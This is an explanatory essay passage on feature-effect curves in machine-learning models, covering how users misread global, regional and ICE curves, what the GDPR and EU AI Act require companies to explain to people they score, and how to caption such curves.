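Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on how explanations of models go wrong in *Why do explanations fail?*. In their account, an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful to the model and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. They found that most research on failures has concentrated on technical ones. Explanations often leave out interactions and correlations between features, and users may then think an explanation contradicts what they know about those features. For instance, somebody who knows that Sundays have no rush hour may reject a correct global curve that shows one.

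More detailed explanations can also cause problems. Bove and colleagues describe how users expect similar cases to have similar explanations and may take a difference as proof that the model is unfair. Regional curves could easily prompt this reaction. Two defendants with the same record, aged 31 and 33, would receive different curves, and both might reasonably ask why. The difference is informative if the model changes abruptly between the two cases, but if the interaction is smooth, the abrupt change comes only from where the search drew the border between regions. Anyone who receives a regional curve should therefore learn which of these applies.

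Even specialists can misdescribe a global curve. Rentals peak at midday on days off, so any midday bump in the global curve for the hour would reflect real leisure rides. MCML's article nonetheless describes the curve as having a midday bump that "reflects no real behavior". The article also refers to averaging over all riders, although each row of the table describes an hour, not a rider. Such misreadings do no harm in an article about bicycles, but they would matter in a letter explaining why a lender turned someone down.

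### What companies owe the people they score

In the EU, an important ruling on such letters is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy.

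The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. People need this explanation to express their view and contest the decision. It must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation is enough. It must also show people which of their data the company used.

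One passage of the judgment is directly relevant to feature curves. For profiling like this, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. The answer depends on that person's local effects and on a threshold, so neither a general statement such as "we weight these data equally" nor an average over all customers provides it.

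Return to the applicant who has missed payments and is 3 points short of approval. These are the explanations the lender could offer:

| What the lender provides | Does it show how other data would have changed this result? |
|---|---|
| Global curve of a black box | Only if the feature has no interactions; here it has the wrong direction |
| Regional curve | Approximately, if little heterogeneity remains in the region |
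| Shape functions of the GAM that makes the decision | Yes, for any combination of features |
| The applicant's own ICE curve | Yes, for one feature at a time |

In every row, the applicant also needs the score and the threshold. The shape functions have a further advantage because the lender applies them when it computes the score. A curve drawn afterwards from a black box describes the result of the procedure but isn't part of it. A court would have to decide whether such a curve satisfies the words "actually applied", but an ICE curve is at least correct about the applicant's own score.

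The expert appointed by the Austrian court had asked for much more, including the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned to the woman for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. For a scoring system that adds up points, these intervals and values are its shape functions in table form. Plotting them could make them easier to understand, and the GDPR's recitals mention visualisation as a way to inform people where appropriate. European guidelines that the Court cites also call for "real, tangible examples". A curve with a mark at the applicant's own value and a line at the threshold would come close to such an example.

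Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but the Court reiterated that companies must not withhold all information on that ground. An ICE curve may be a reasonable compromise, since it shows how the model's prediction for one person changes with one feature and reveals much less than the formula.

A global curve is easier to justify before any decision has been made. The GDPR also requires companies to provide meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions when they collect people's data. At that point there is no result to explain, so a company can only describe in general how the model treats each feature. The curve should still come with its exceptions, because a person with missed payments would otherwise be misled about what raises the score.

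Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in the procedure behind a decision, and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As the trade association Leaseurope notes, the list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can also apply when a bank employee decides with the help of a score.

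A global curve could help explain the system's role in general, for instance by showing that income affects the score much more than age does. But it can't identify the main elements of a decision, which differ between applicants. In the lender's case, the missed payments are probably a main element, and the global curve for accounts doesn't show how they matter.

It is unclear whether anyone can already rely on Article 86. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, but the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. One can therefore argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, or that it will have no practical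 effect until the end of 2027. The GDPR right applies in either case, because the AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

### What to write under a curve

An organisation that publishes a global curve can prevent many wrong conclusions with a few sentences underneath it. For the invented lender, they might read:

> This curve shows the average change in credit score, in points, when only the number of open accounts changes, across everyone who applied in 2025. For the one applicant in five who has missed payments, the score moves in the opposite direction, falling by 3 points with each additional account. The curve does not show whether opening or closing accounts makes anyone more likely to repay.

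The first sentence gives the scale and says that everything else stays fixed. Points need no further explanation, but if the vertical axis is in log-odds, it helps to add what a typical step means for two different people, such as a rise from 5% to 8% for one and from 50% to 62% for the other.

The population matters because the average would change with the mix of applicants, even if the model stayed the same. A reader who knows that the average covers applicants from 2025 can at least ask whether they resemble current applicants.

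It is harder to describe the spread in plain language. A standard deviation means little to most people. The share of cases whose prediction moves against the curve is easier to understand. It doesn't reveal how far those predictions move, so the caption should also state the effect in that group. The share only works when the direction matters, however. For the hour of the day, where every curve goes up and down, a typical deviation in rentals is more useful:

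> The curve shows the average effect of the hour on predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. For a typical hour in the data, the model's response differs from this curve by about 96 rentals. On weekends and holidays, predicted rentals have no morning commuting peak and are highest in the middle of the day.

The exceptions are probably the most useful part of a caption, because readers can check whether they belong to one of the groups listed. The list should include small groups with large errors. The caption should also make clear how thorough the search for exceptions was. "We compared men and women and found no difference" is a much weaker statement than "we searched all 13 features and found no group that differs". If a curve has no listed exceptions, readers can't tell which of these applies, or whether anyone looked at all.

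A caption for the ethnicity curve in the COMPAS analysis would also need to state that the model predicts COMPAS scores and was not built to show who reoffends or how the commercial system works. Without this, even a reader who understood the scale, the population and the two exceptional groups could draw the wrong conclusion from the plot.

Bove and colleagues point out that when several methods explain the same model differently, a company whose interests conflict with those of its users can choose the explanation that suits it. A lender could publish an accurate and reassuring global curve but withhold the regional ones. Regulators could make this harder by requiring companies to name the method they used and to publish a regional curve for any group whose predictions move in the opposite direction to the global curve.

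Applicants can't learn about their own scores from a caption, so it should include instructions for obtaining their individual curves. Before publication, it also helps to show the plot and caption to a few people who have never seen the model and ask them what the model predicts for a particular case, such as a Sunday at eight in the morning. If they get it wrong, the caption should be rewritten.
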